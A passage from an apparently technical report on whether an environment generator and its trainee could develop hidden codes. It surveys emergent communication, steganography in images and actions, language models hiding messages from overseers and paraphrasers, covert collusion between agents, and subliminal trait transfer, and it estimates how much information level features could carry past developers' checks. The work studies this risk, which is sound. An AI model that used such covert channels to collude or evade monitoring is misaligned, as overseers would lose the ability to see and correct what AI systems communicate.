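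Standard training methods can make this worse. Developers often add a small reward for unpredictable behaviour, called an entropy bonus, so that agents keep trying new things. The bonus pulls $x$ and $y$ back towards 0. In the two-door example, the code would never form if the bonus removed more than a tenth of each at every update.

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) also makes this point, and adds that a receiver with a single best act when it ignores messages should go on ignoring a sender whose messages are nearly random. The ten-door level is easier in this respect because all the doors are equally good, so even a faint pattern in the paint could determine which one the receiver picks.

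Their main experiment is nevertheless very close to the ten-door level. The sender sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The receiver sees the symbol and a digit of its own, and has to name the sum of the two digits. Both earn 1 if the answer is right, so their interests coincide completely. The receiver's own digit leaves ten possible answers, so without communication the pair averages about 0.1, as in the corridor. With ordinary reinforcement learning, none of 50 runs got above 0.2.

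### What has helped

Eccles and colleagues then added a term to each agent's training objective. The sender's term rewarded messages that varied a lot overall but were fairly predictable from what the sender had seen. The receiver's term rewarded acting differently with the message than without it. Neither term specified what any symbol should mean. The receiver's term alone produced a useful code in 88% of runs, the sender's term alone in 98%, and the two together in all 50 runs.

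In the two-door formula, these terms push $y$ or $x$ away from 0, which gives the other agent something to learn from. Measurements during training fit this account. With the listening term, the sender's potential gain from communicating rose before the receiver's did.

A second game, Treasure Hunt, took 500 steps per episode. One agent could find out which of four tunnels held treasure but could never reach it. Its partner could reach the treasure but had to search for it. A useful code emerged in 28% of runs with neither extra term and in 94% with both. Many of the codes were incomplete. In a typical successful run, the first agent reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. When Eccles and colleagues replaced its messages with the symbol for that tunnel, the partner reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally, so it was clearly acting on the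 symbol.

Foerster and colleagues had tried a more direct remedy in 2016. In their method, DIAL, the sender's output feeds straight into the receiver's network during training. The training algorithm can then trace the receiver's error back through the message and calculate how the sender should have changed it, so the sender doesn't have to discover this by trial and error. After training, the agents exchange only on–off signals.

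On the prisoner riddle with three agents, DIAL and a trial-and-error method both reached the best possible score within 5,000 episodes. With four agents, those that had separate networks and learned by trial and error did no better than agents that could not communicate. In another task, two agents exchanged one bit per step about a handwritten digit and received a reward only at the end of the fifth step. Trial and error also failed on this task, but DIAL found a working binary code.

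In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues instead rewarded agents for influencing each other. At each step, their program compared what a second agent was about to do with what it would have done if the first had acted differently. The larger the difference, the larger the first agent's reward. In a game called Cleanup, where agents gather apples and have to keep a river clean, one agent trained this way learned to stand still unless it was going after an apple. A second agent that could not see the apple took the movement as a sign that there was one. With no message channel, the agents had made a binary code out of walking and standing, which makes this the closest of these experiments to a code in wall paint.

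In a later experiment, the agents did have a channel for messages, and each was rewarded for its own score. The agents most influenced by messages tended to score higher (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in a second game), so the messages were probably useful to them.

The influence reward failed when Eccles and colleagues tried it in their digit game, where again none of 50 runs succeeded. They attribute this to the fact that a sender earns the reward for changing the receiver's behaviour, whether or not its messages depend on what it has seen. Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that misled others would lose its influence. This restraint might be absent in one-off encounters.

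### Messages that nobody reads

Positive signalling can also appear by accident. Lowe and colleagues had pairs of agents exchange messages and then play a small game whose payoffs changed every round. The messages predicted what the sender was about to do, even though the receivers hardly used them. When the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the link between the sender's original messages and its actions was almost as strong, at 0.198 compared with 0.202 on their measure for the smallest games.

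The link came from the network's design. The same network produced both the act and the message, and its internal features sorted situations by the act it would produce, so even an untrained message layer picked up some of that sorting. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for acting and messaging, the measure fell to 0.028.

A generator could produce the same kind of accident, because the network that chooses the paint also receives the position of the prize. Suppose its untrained rule gives each of the ten doors a fixed colour, picked arbitrarily from ten. Some doors will share a colour, and on average about 6.5 colours will be in use, so a trainee that learned the rule would find the prize in about 65% of levels. A real untrained network would usually choose colours much less consistently, so the gain would be smaller. But $x$ would probably not start at exactly 0, so the trainee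 would have something to notice. The pattern would start as a cue, like the dog's bared teeth, and training could turn it into a signal.

The receivers ignored the messages because they could learn about as much from the payoffs, which both agents could see. This suggests that a code is less likely to emerge in levels where the trainee can easily work out the answer honestly. In a level that is too hard for the trainee, the paint can add more information.

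### Partly opposed interests

Most of these experiments gave the agents identical rewards, but a generator and the agent it trains often have different ones. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) varied the amount of conflict. The sender and receiver each have a target on a circle. The receiver picks a point, and each agent is rewarded for how close that point is to its own target. Their interests are identical when the targets are 0° apart and opposed when they are 180° apart. Standard learning methods produced communication under partial conflict, but less information got through as the angle grew, and the amount was negligible from 120° upwards.

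The same work returned to the negotiation game in which selfish agents had failed to use their symbols. It found that communication emerged only when both sides benefited, and that an agent with nothing to gain learned to stay silent. It also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which a message influences the receiver in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* explains that manipulation tends to undermine itself because receivers lose their reason to listen.

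A generator with a target solve rate shares the trainee's interests only up to that target. The circle results make it plausible that agents could learn a code where their interests overlap, though nobody seems to have tested this kind of conflict.

### When agents must first find the channel

A sender in the Lewis game knows which of its choices the receiver will see. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) tested a sender without this knowledge, placing it and a receiver in separate rooms. The receiver had to leave by one of two exits, earning 1 for the right one and −0.5 for the wrong one, and only the sender knew which was right. The sender could send a hint only when both agents were in working phone booths.

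Guessing earns 0.25 on average, and all five standard methods tested ended at that score, including one with an influence reward. The senders never reached the booth, because walking to it earns nothing unless the sender then sends a consistent hint and the receiver acts on it correctly.

Lo and colleagues solved the problem in two stages. They first rewarded the agents for being in places where one agent's actions could change what the other observed, which led the sender to take the shortest route to the booth. They then used DIAL to teach the agents a code. If either stage was left out, the agents went back to guessing.

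Wall paint that surrounds the trainee from its first step is an easy channel to find, but blocks in a maze are harder to use. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the trainee saw only a small patch around itself, so it couldn't get a signal from a block in a far corner until it got there. A generator would have to learn which blocks the trainee sees early enough to act on, and the usual rewards give it no incentive to learn this.

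### Strangers and handshakes

A learned code normally works only between the agents that learned it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) distinguishes codes that agents fix over many episodes from codes that they work out within a single episode. Agents that train together usually end up with the fixed kind. Their weights store the code, but they have not learned how to agree on a new one.

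With ten doors and ten colours, there are 3,628,800 perfect codes. If two generator–trainee pairs each learn one independently and then swap trainees, each trainee's success rate will drop from 100% to 10% on average, because a given colour has a one in ten chance of meaning the same door in both codes.

A version of this that looks more deliberate occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Researchers who want a varied collection of Hanabi agents may reward a pair for scoring well together and badly with agents from other pairs. The reward is meant to make each pair develop its own style of play, but a pair can satisfy it more easily by learning a "handshake", an early move that only the two partners would make or answer in a particular way. The agents then cooperate if the handshake succeeds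 and play badly on purpose if it fails.

A handshake identifies who is playing but may reveal nothing about the cards. A generator could do something similar by putting the same small mark in all its levels. A trainee that recognised the mark could follow one policy in those levels and another everywhere else, even if the mark gave no hint of the right door. Ordinary training doesn't reward the trainee for doing worse elsewhere, so the full Hanabi version seems unlikely. PAIRED's reward is closer to the Hanabi set-up, because the generator and its antagonist gain when the antagonist does well and the protagonist does badly.

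### How much of this carries over to a generator?

Most environment generators are more like the senders in the trial-and-error experiments than those in DIAL. They produce a layout or a program, and a conventional simulator runs it. The training algorithm cannot trace the trainee's error back through the simulator to the choice of paint, so the generator gets only a score. Senders that got only a score did poorly in the harder experiments above. If a neural network simulated the environment, the algorithm could in principle trace the error back to the generator, but only if developers connected the two agents for training in that way.

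Sending only one message per environment does not seriously hinder the generator and trainee from developing a code. The sender in the digit game also sent one message per episode, and with the extra training terms it almost always learned a code. But with only one message, the generator and trainee cannot work out a code during an episode. They would have to develop it over many levels and store it in their weights, or in written notes if they keep any.

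The late reward matters more, mainly because it is noisy. In the two-door game, a receiver that picks the right door always gets the prize, but a trainee may pick the right door and then get lost on the way. If it reaches its chosen door only 30% of the time, the sender needs about 28,000 attempts with each colour, instead of 5,000, to detect the same slight tendency to respond to the signal. A code would therefore be easier to start once the trainee had basic competence.

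A changing trainee can lose a half-formed code before the generator has learned to rely on it, but no code can form unless the trainee changes. The trainee probably learns to use signals more readily than the receivers in these experiments, because the paint is part of its normal observations and every level trains it to use whatever predicts reward. Getting the generator to respond is harder.

Some features of existing systems could encourage or discourage a code. An entropy bonus for varied levels makes the paint more random and weakens any code. SPADE's reward tends to do the opposite, because it rewards the designer for how much a hint improves the trainee's return. This resembles the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, except that the change has to be an improvement. If a code did form, it might use more signals than it needs. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*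 (2024), a review of these experiments, reports that senders tend to use all the capacity they have, because longer messages are easier for receivers to tell apart. A generator might therefore mark the same door with the paint, the floor and the lighting.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks that started with random weights. Language models start with much shared knowledge, so the problem of $x$ and $y$ both being 0 may not apply to them. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) asked one copy of a model to describe two words so that another copy, with no shared memory or joint training, could tell which was the target. Most models managed this when they could signal openly but did much worse when they had to avoid obvious signals, though one stayed close to perfect. Both copies' prompts described the task as a signalling game, which a generator's prompt normally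 would not.

In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) ran a simulated market in which one seller used its choice of first letter to signal to another whether to hold or lower its price. The second seller followed the code, while a copy of the same model that was not given the code did not react to the wording. Here too, the experimenter did the hard part, inventing the code, and gave it to the sellers in their instructions.

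## Can the message hide in features that look irrelevant?

The two price-signalling sellers' messages looked like ordinary sentences because the code was only in the first letters. Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary so that nobody suspects there is a message, whereas cryptography scrambles a message without concealing that it exists.

### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard example of covert signalling in 1984. Two accomplices in separate prison cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. They need messages that look innocent to the warden but have another meaning for the two of them.

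*Steganography in Game Actions* (Chang and Echizen, 2024) formalises the problem. The sender combines a message $m$ with an ordinary object $c$, called the cover, to produce $s = E(m, c)$. The receiver recovers the message with a decoding rule, $\hat{m} = D(s)$. The scheme works if nobody can statistically distinguish these objects from unmodified covers. A passive warden only inspects the objects, while an active one also alters them to destroy any hidden message. The warden is usually assumed to know everything about the scheme except the key, a secret setting that the sender and receiver share.

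In the ten-door level, the generator and trainee are the prisoners, the levels are their letters, and the developers who check the levels are the warden. The prize is equally likely to be behind each door, so a ten-colour code uses each colour in a tenth of the levels, just as a generator painting at random would. A developer could not detect the code with any statistical test of the paint alone, but one who also recorded where the prizes were would see within a few dozen levels that each prize location had its own colour.

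Unlike Simmons's prisoners, who could have agreed on a code before their arrest, a generator and trainee have to develop one while already being monitored. An experiment in which training alone leads agents to hide messages is therefore stronger evidence here than one that gives them a way to do it.

### Photographs hidden in maps

Training alone produced a hidden channel in CycleGAN, a method for converting one kind of image into another. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, learned to turn photographs into maps, and another, $G$, learned the reverse.

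The training objective had two parts. One was realism: further networks, called discriminators, learned to tell generated images from real ones, and $F$ and $G$ lost points when the discriminators succeeded. The other was a "cyclic consistency loss", which penalised any change after a round trip:

$$\lVert GFx - x \rVert + \lVert FGy - y \rVert$$

Here $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is a map, so $GFx$ is the result of converting the photograph into a map and back. This loss was meant to make the visible contents of the map match those of the photograph. But a map leaves out roof colours and the positions of trees, so a vast number of photographs fit the same map, and its visible contents don't determine which one $G$ should return. The loss can still become very small if $F$ puts the missing details into the map in a form that the discriminator doesn't penalise.

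Chu and colleagues studied a system that converted photographs to maps and back, and found that the maps contained hidden details of the photographs. In one photograph that the system had not seen in training, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots back in place. When the researchers amplified the contrast in generated maps, they found fine variation in areas that had looked blank.

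They then acted, in effect, as an active warden. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect, so most of the information was in fine, faint detail rather than in the shapes a person would recognise. In another test, they edited a tree into a field at two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. Adding both changes to the original map gave a reconstruction with both trees.

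The fine detail also meets this report's definition of a signal, because training shaped both $F$, which writes it, and $G$, which reads it. Chu and colleagues measured how much they had to alter an unrelated map to make $G$ produce a photograph of their choice. The change needed shrank during training, so $G$ was becoming more responsive to faint detail while $F$ was learning to produce it.

This is strong evidence that a hidden code can arise without intention, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The training algorithm could trace $G$'s error back through the map to $F$, as in DIAL, which avoided the start-up problem that defeats senders who get only a score. The loss also required nearly exact recovery of the photograph, far more than most generators' rewards require. The code's fragility may not be typical either, because training never disturbed the maps and so didn't favour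 a sturdier code.

### Messages in useless observations

A test closer to environment design would let one agent control some useless part of what another agent sees while it learns. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, ran such a test. Their setting is a "Cheap Talk MDP", where an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner sees the full state. The cheap-talk version adds a sender with an objective of its own and a fixed rule for attaching a message to each state. Messages have no effect on the task. If $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probabilities of each next state and $\mathcal{R}$ the reward, swapping one message $m$ for another, $m'$, changes neither of them, whatever the state $s$ and the action $a$:

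$$\mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid s, m, a) = \mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid s, m', a) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{R}(s, m, a) = \mathcal{R}(s, m', a)$$

The messages are therefore strictly incidental features. They also add no information, because each one depends only on a state that the learner can already see. The sender can't observe the learner's actions or weights, and its rule stays fixed throughout a learner's training.

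Lu and colleagues prove that such a sender has no influence on some learners. If the learner keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and message, and starts out treating all messages alike, the sender makes no difference to its behaviour. Each state always arrives with the same message, so the message only relabels the rows of the table. A learner guaranteed to reach the best policy will still reach it, although the sender may slow it down. The sender can influence neural networks because they have no separate entries. An update for one observation also changes what the network does in others, and the sender's messages can alter which observations look alike.

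Lu and colleagues trained the sender across whole learning runs:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the sender.
2. Train new learners from scratch with each copy, keeping the copy fixed throughout.
3. Score each copy by the learners' average reward over their entire training. An "ally" gets a higher score when learners do well, and an "adversary" when they do badly.
4. Shift the sender towards the copies that scored best, and repeat.

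This takes very many learners. In Cartpole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, 1,024 rounds used 8,388,608 learners. The task is so small that the run still took only two hours on four graphics processors.

In Cartpole, the sender controlled two numbers that the learner saw alongside the four describing the cart and pole. Learners paired with the adversary did far worse than learners that received only zeros or the output of a fixed random network, while learners paired with the ally improved faster. The experiments also covered two other simple control tasks and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Each curve averages ten learners trained with a single sender, so the results show that the effect is consistent across learners but not how reliably the method produces a good sender.

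In Cartpole, Lu and colleagues also compared the updates that the learner's network would get from the early and late parts of an episode. With the adversary, the early updates undid the late ones, while with the ally the two reinforced each other. The ally's messages even helped more than messages giving a trained agent's action preferences. So the most helpful message need not give the right actions, and someone who searched a generator's levels only for leaked answers could miss a signal that helped the trainee in another way.

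Lu and colleagues also trained one sender to act during the learner's training and another to take over afterwards. In one task, the learner practised moving a robot arm to a blue circle. After training, the second sender used its messages to move the arm to a yellow circle instead, almost as accurately as an agent that controlled the arm directly. The second sender had never practised on that particular learner, but it could still succeed because the first sender had made learners respond to messages in a consistent way.

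The sender can hide its message in ordinary observations that the learner doesn't need, so no special channel is required. A Cartpole learner needs only two of its four observations, and when the sender disturbed the other two, the results were similar to those with added messages. Many environments contain such unneeded features.

Wall paint is a more powerful channel than these messages in that it can give the trainee new information. The corridor's trainee can't see where the prize is, but the paint colour can depend on the prize's location. The proof about table-based learners then no longer applies, and a trainee with one table entry per colour would go from 10% to 100% success.

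The experiment differs most from a real generator in its training method, because a real generator usually learns alongside one trainee. Lu and colleagues also trained a hostile sender by ordinary reinforcement learning while the learner was training. That sender had the added advantages of being able to change its messages over time and choose them at random, but the learner eventually learned to ignore them. A helpful sender might do better, because a learner has no reason to ignore useful messages. Developers would come closer to the original method if they kept the same generator through many successive trainees and scored it on how each one turned out, but with perhaps dozens of trainees instead of millions.

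### Messages in ordinary-looking actions

A generator that places walls and goals one at a time is taking actions, so its moves could carry a message just as a game player's can. In *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021), a sender receives a message and then plays a game unrelated to it. The receiver watches the whole game and guesses the message. The two share a reward that combines the game score with a bonus for a correct guess.

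One method encodes the message in choices that have little effect on the score. The sender starts with a policy that is as random as it can be while still playing well, then uses the message to make the choices that would otherwise be random. If going left and going right are equally good, left can stand for 0 and right for 1, and over many messages the sender will still go left half the time.

The room for a message at each choice depends on the policy's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability:

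$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of one bit. If one action has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, and a forced move has none.

Small amounts of information in each action add up over a long game. In Cartpole, the sender conveyed a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image (256 bits) without errors while achieving the maximum score. In the video game Pong, it conveyed a 22-by-22-pixel image (484 bits) without errors while achieving a maximal or near-maximal score. When the environment replaced 5% of the Pong sender's actions with random ones, the sender still won about 80% of its games.

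Sokota and colleagues gave both sides the policy and the coding procedure in advance, so these results measure how much a channel can hold. On a small grid, they also tested a sender that had to learn a code by ordinary reinforcement learning, paired with a receiver that always made the best possible guess. The pair did well with 8 or 32 possible messages, but with 128 the receiver guessed right only slightly more than half the time.

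Chang and Echizen's agents learned to encode a message in their routes through a maze. In each of 100 mazes, they trained two agents to walk from one corner to the opposite one, with one agent standing for 0 and the other for 1. A third network, the observer, watched a route and guessed which agent had taken it. The agents earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and another 1 if their route was identifiable. They finished 99% and 98% of the mazes, taking almost exactly the minimum 14 steps, and the observer identified the agent from 96% and 93% of their completed routes.

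An eavesdropper had access to the method but not to the random seeds and settings used for the agents. It trained a detector on its own agents, then used it to tell the original agents' message-carrying routes from ordinary ones. The detector was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the agents were directly rewarded for being recognisable, which a generator normally isn't. They also conveyed only one bit per maze, while an empty grid of that size has 3,432 shortest routes, enough for 11.7 bits.

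The receiver may see only the results of actions and not the actions themselves. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, worked out the highest reliable rate in that case:

$$C = \max_{\pi} I(X; S^+ \mid S)$$

where $X$ is the action, $S$ the current state and $S^+$ the next one. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the next state reveals about which action the sender took. A policy that always does the same thing in a given state conveys nothing, because the observer could have predicted the action anyway. If the environment responds unpredictably, the next state reveals less and the rate falls.

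A higher rate can also lower the reward. In a ball-catching game where the best reward was 1.66, Wu and colleagues could send 0.2 bits per step without errors at a reward of 1.5. If they tolerated one wrong bit in 10,000, the reward was 1.6.

*Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) avoids this drawback for policies that are already random. The sender takes each action exactly as often as before, whatever the message. That would normally make communication impossible, but the sender and receiver share a stream of random numbers, and the message is encoded in the relationship between the actions and those numbers. In simulated grid, taxi and battery-management tasks, the receiver could recover short messages almost perfectly after 40 to 50 steps. Recovery improved with more randomness in the policy and worsened with more noise in the environment. The paper proposes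 the method for marking a policy so that its owner can recognise copies. A generator and trainee have no shared secret of this kind by default, although two copies of one model share weights.

A generator can hide more information in a level when more levels would earn it about the same reward. Developers deliberately increase the number of such levels because they want variety. An entropy bonus discourages a code if it rewards the generator for being unpredictable even to someone who knows where the prize is. But if developers only measure how varied the finished levels are, a code that uses ten colours to signal the prize's location will get the best possible score for colour.

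### Hidden messages between language models

Most of the senders above were rewarded for getting a message across. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models can start hiding messages when the reward is merely badly specified. The dataset had biased labels, so a model could earn more reward by subtly passing on sensitive demographic information. An overseer checked the text, and nobody prompted the models to hide anything. Hidden communication arose both when reinforcement learning changed the models' weights and when the weights stayed fixed and the models received feedback in their prompts. Neither overseeing the text nor having another model paraphrase the messages fully prevented it.

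This is closer to the situation of a generator whose reward is a target solve rate. The developers want suitable tasks, but the reward measures the solve rate, and a hidden message is one way to change it. The main difference is that Mathew's models wrote text for each other, whereas an environment generator has to communicate through a level or program that also functions as a task.

The codes in that work may have started from existing associations. The final texts were often somewhat related in meaning to the information they carried, and in an early trial with an older model, GPT-2, a receiver could learn a little from a sender that training had not changed. Cues become signals in this way, which suggests that some carriers would be easier to use than wall paint. For example, three lamps in a corridor may suggest door three to a language model without further training.

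In a separate test, the agents did not develop a secret code. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, asked one copy of the small model gpt-4o-mini to get the number 35,000 to another copy. A third agent, the regulator, blocked any message that appeared to contain numerical information. After each round, the sender learned whether the regulator had blocked its message or the receiver had failed to find the number. In ten runs of ten rounds each, the receiver never found it. Some clues were so explicit that the regulator blocked them, and the rest, such as "milestone that stands tall", were too vague for the receiver to understand.

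Huang and colleagues conclude that the risk is much lower when agents have no prior coordination and work under strict monitoring, but their evidence comes from one particularly hard set-up. The secret never changed, so the pair could not learn which messages went with which secrets. There were so many possible numbers that the pair learned very little from wrong guesses. By contrast, a trainee that guesses among ten doors is right 10% of the time, which gives both sides some correct guesses to learn from. The result also may not hold for stronger models. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some recent frontier models developed covert channels through repeated interaction, despite instructions to keep the information confidential.

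### What an environment can carry

An environment is in some ways a better place to hide a message than a map. The blank areas of a real map are uniform, so the message CycleGAN hid in its maps had to be faint, which made it easy to destroy. Levels are supposed to differ from each other, so a generator can use differences as large as red versus blue, which would survive JPEG compression and still look like ordinary variety.

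The table lists some features that could carry a message, with an invented example of each. A feature with $n$ interchangeable options can carry up to $\log_2 n$ bits.

| Carrier | Example of a choice that doesn't affect the task | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Which of 16 unused cells contains a harmless block | 16 | 4 |
| Texture | Which of ten colours the walls are | 10 | 3.3 |
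| Names | Which of four names each of two variables has | 16 | 4 |
| Comments | Which of eight equivalent wordings a comment uses | 8 | 3 |
| Task order | Which order four independent tasks come in | 24 | 4.6 |

The trainee also has to receive the feature in time to use it. Variable names are visible to an agent that has to read a program's code, but not to one that only plays the program. Task order can carry a message only to a trainee that receives the tasks together or remembers the earlier ones.

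There is some evidence that comments affect performance. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system with a proposer that writes coding tasks and a solver that attempts them. The proposer's programs sometimes had comments that explained the code or served as notes while the model worked out what to write. When the developers removed all comments and built-in descriptions, performance dropped significantly. They suggest this is perhaps because the code was then the only "communication" channel left between proposer and solver. Removing variables declared outside the functions also lowered performance, so they kept those variables in the final version. These results don't show that the proposer and solver shared a private code, since honest explanations help any reader and a model may write better programs when it can make notes.

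Identifying one of ten doors takes about 3.3 bits. Of the features in the table, only the comment would carry too little information to do this alone. Each of its eight wordings could still stand for a group of doors, which would raise the trainee's success rate to 80%.

A similar limit applies to any level. A message of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible forms, so a trainee that received no message could guess one at random and be right about once in $2^b$ tries. If its best possible success rate without a message is $p$, a message of $b$ bits can therefore raise that rate to at most $2^b p$. In the tool-use experiment of Guo and colleagues, success on generated tasks rose from 0.138 to around 0.5. To produce that rise by signalling alone, with no gain in skill, the generator would have needed to send at least 1.9 bits per task, slightly less than the 2 bits that a choice between four wordings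 can carry.

A lack of space is therefore unlikely to prevent a code. Learning the code is harder, because each symbol in an arbitrary code has to be learned separately. In the corridor, each of the ten colours comes up once in ten levels. If a maze had 3,432 equally likely answers and a separate symbol for each, the trainee would see a given symbol about once in 3,432 levels, and the generator would get just as little practice using it. A coarse hint, such as whether to start by going up or right, would be much easier to learn and could still double the trainee's success rate.

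## Does it matter if generator and trainee are copies of one model?

SPADE uses one set of weights both to write environments and to play in them, and many other systems start the two roles from the same model. The generator and trainee then share associations from earlier training, which the small networks in the signalling experiments did not. Work since 2025 suggests that starting from the same model can let one language model influence another through data that looks meaningless.

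### Preferences carried by numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data unrelated to that trait. The teacher here builds no environments. It only produces text for the student to imitate. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

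1. Give a model a standing instruction, such as "You love cats".
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the model, without the instruction, to reproduce those answers.
5. Ask the copy 50 questions of the type "What is your favorite animal?"

With a wolf-loving teacher, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best run with the model's default prompt. The dolphin preference did not transfer. Cloud and colleagues had found that animal preferences transferred reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They also found that numbers, code and written reasoning from a misaligned teacher could make a student misaligned.

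Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, added seven kinds of carrier. Lists of people's names transmitted all nine animal preferences tested. News summaries transmitted a love of whales almost perfectly but did not transmit a love of giraffes.

### The gradient-step argument

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are.

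A simplified version shows why. Both models start at weights $\theta_0$, and some earlier training has moved the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in each output, on the chosen inputs, for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. A student that reduces the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes its weights by

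$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so neither can the overlap. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the teacher's outputs for those inputs, so even lists of numbers give a positive overlap if the change affects them slightly. A student with different starting weights has its own matrix $J'$, and its outputs also differ from the teacher's by some amount $d$ unrelated to the trait. Its step is $\eta J'^\top(J\Delta_T + d)$, which may point in any direction.

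*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first training step, while real training takes many, and later steps may not keep moving the student towards the teacher. A student can also move towards the teacher overall without acquiring the particular trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) addresses this second limitation in an idealised case where the teacher took a single training step on one labelled example. A student that matches the teacher's other outputs then also moves towards the right label, or at least not away from it, without ever seeing the label.

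The theorem also doesn't directly explain the experiment above with the cat-loving teacher. That teacher had the same weights as its student and differed only in its instructions, so $\Delta_T$ was zero.

### How close the ancestry has to be

The original experiments found no transfer between models with different starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with variants of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They varied the starting weights and the order of the original training data, then ran the number experiment under many settings. They counted the runs in which the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

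| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer does not require shared starting weights, but in the Pythia family it is far weaker without them. In the OLMo family, transfer was also strongest between identical models, but sharing only the starting weights worked no better than sharing only the training data.

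Tang and colleagues also found that a model can pass on a preference well even if it doesn't readily acquire one. Numbers from one half-trained Pythia checkpoint affected later checkpoints more than they affected the checkpoint itself. A generator that is an older frozen copy of the trainee could therefore influence the trainee more than tests on two identical copies would suggest.

### Competing explanations

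Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the cause was "token entanglement". A language model has many more words and number fragments in its vocabulary than dimensions in its final layer, so making one more likely also makes some unrelated ones more likely. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a student that learns to write "087" more often will also write "owl" more often. Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the effect still occurs when the training data contains no entangled numbers. They traced it to a small set of positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

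*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) raises another objection to entanglement. A student trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving model never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, which is hard to explain if training merely made the word "cat" more likely.

In their account, the carrier is a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. They calculated the average shift the cat instruction caused in the teacher's activity. When they removed this shift while the teacher was writing, its numbers transmitted almost nothing. When they added the shift without the instruction, the numbers transmitted the preference. After training, the student's own activity had shifted in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect. If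 the account is right, preferences that a vector can't induce shouldn't transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tried, adding a vector did not induce the preference in Qwen, and none of those four preferences transferred through numbers.

This would explain how training on numbers can pass on a love of cats. The vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as slightly different choices of number. A student that copies these side effects learns the vector, and so acquires the love of cats too. This explanation would also fill the gap in the theorem, because an instruction that acts like a constant shift in activity has much the same effect as a small change in weights.

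Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that the side effects are meaningless. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. If transfer depended on meaningful associations, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have drowned them out and weakened the effect.

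Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about the vector. Hadley and Gultepe's students copied it when the teacher had been steered with a vector, but not when the teacher had been given an instruction, even though the preference transferred in both cases. Part of the conflict may come from measurement, because Hadley and Gultepe took their vectors from requests to talk about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues took theirs from the instruction to love it. The two groups also used different models. But a difference in measurement doesn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a vector directly from an instructed teacher's numbers.

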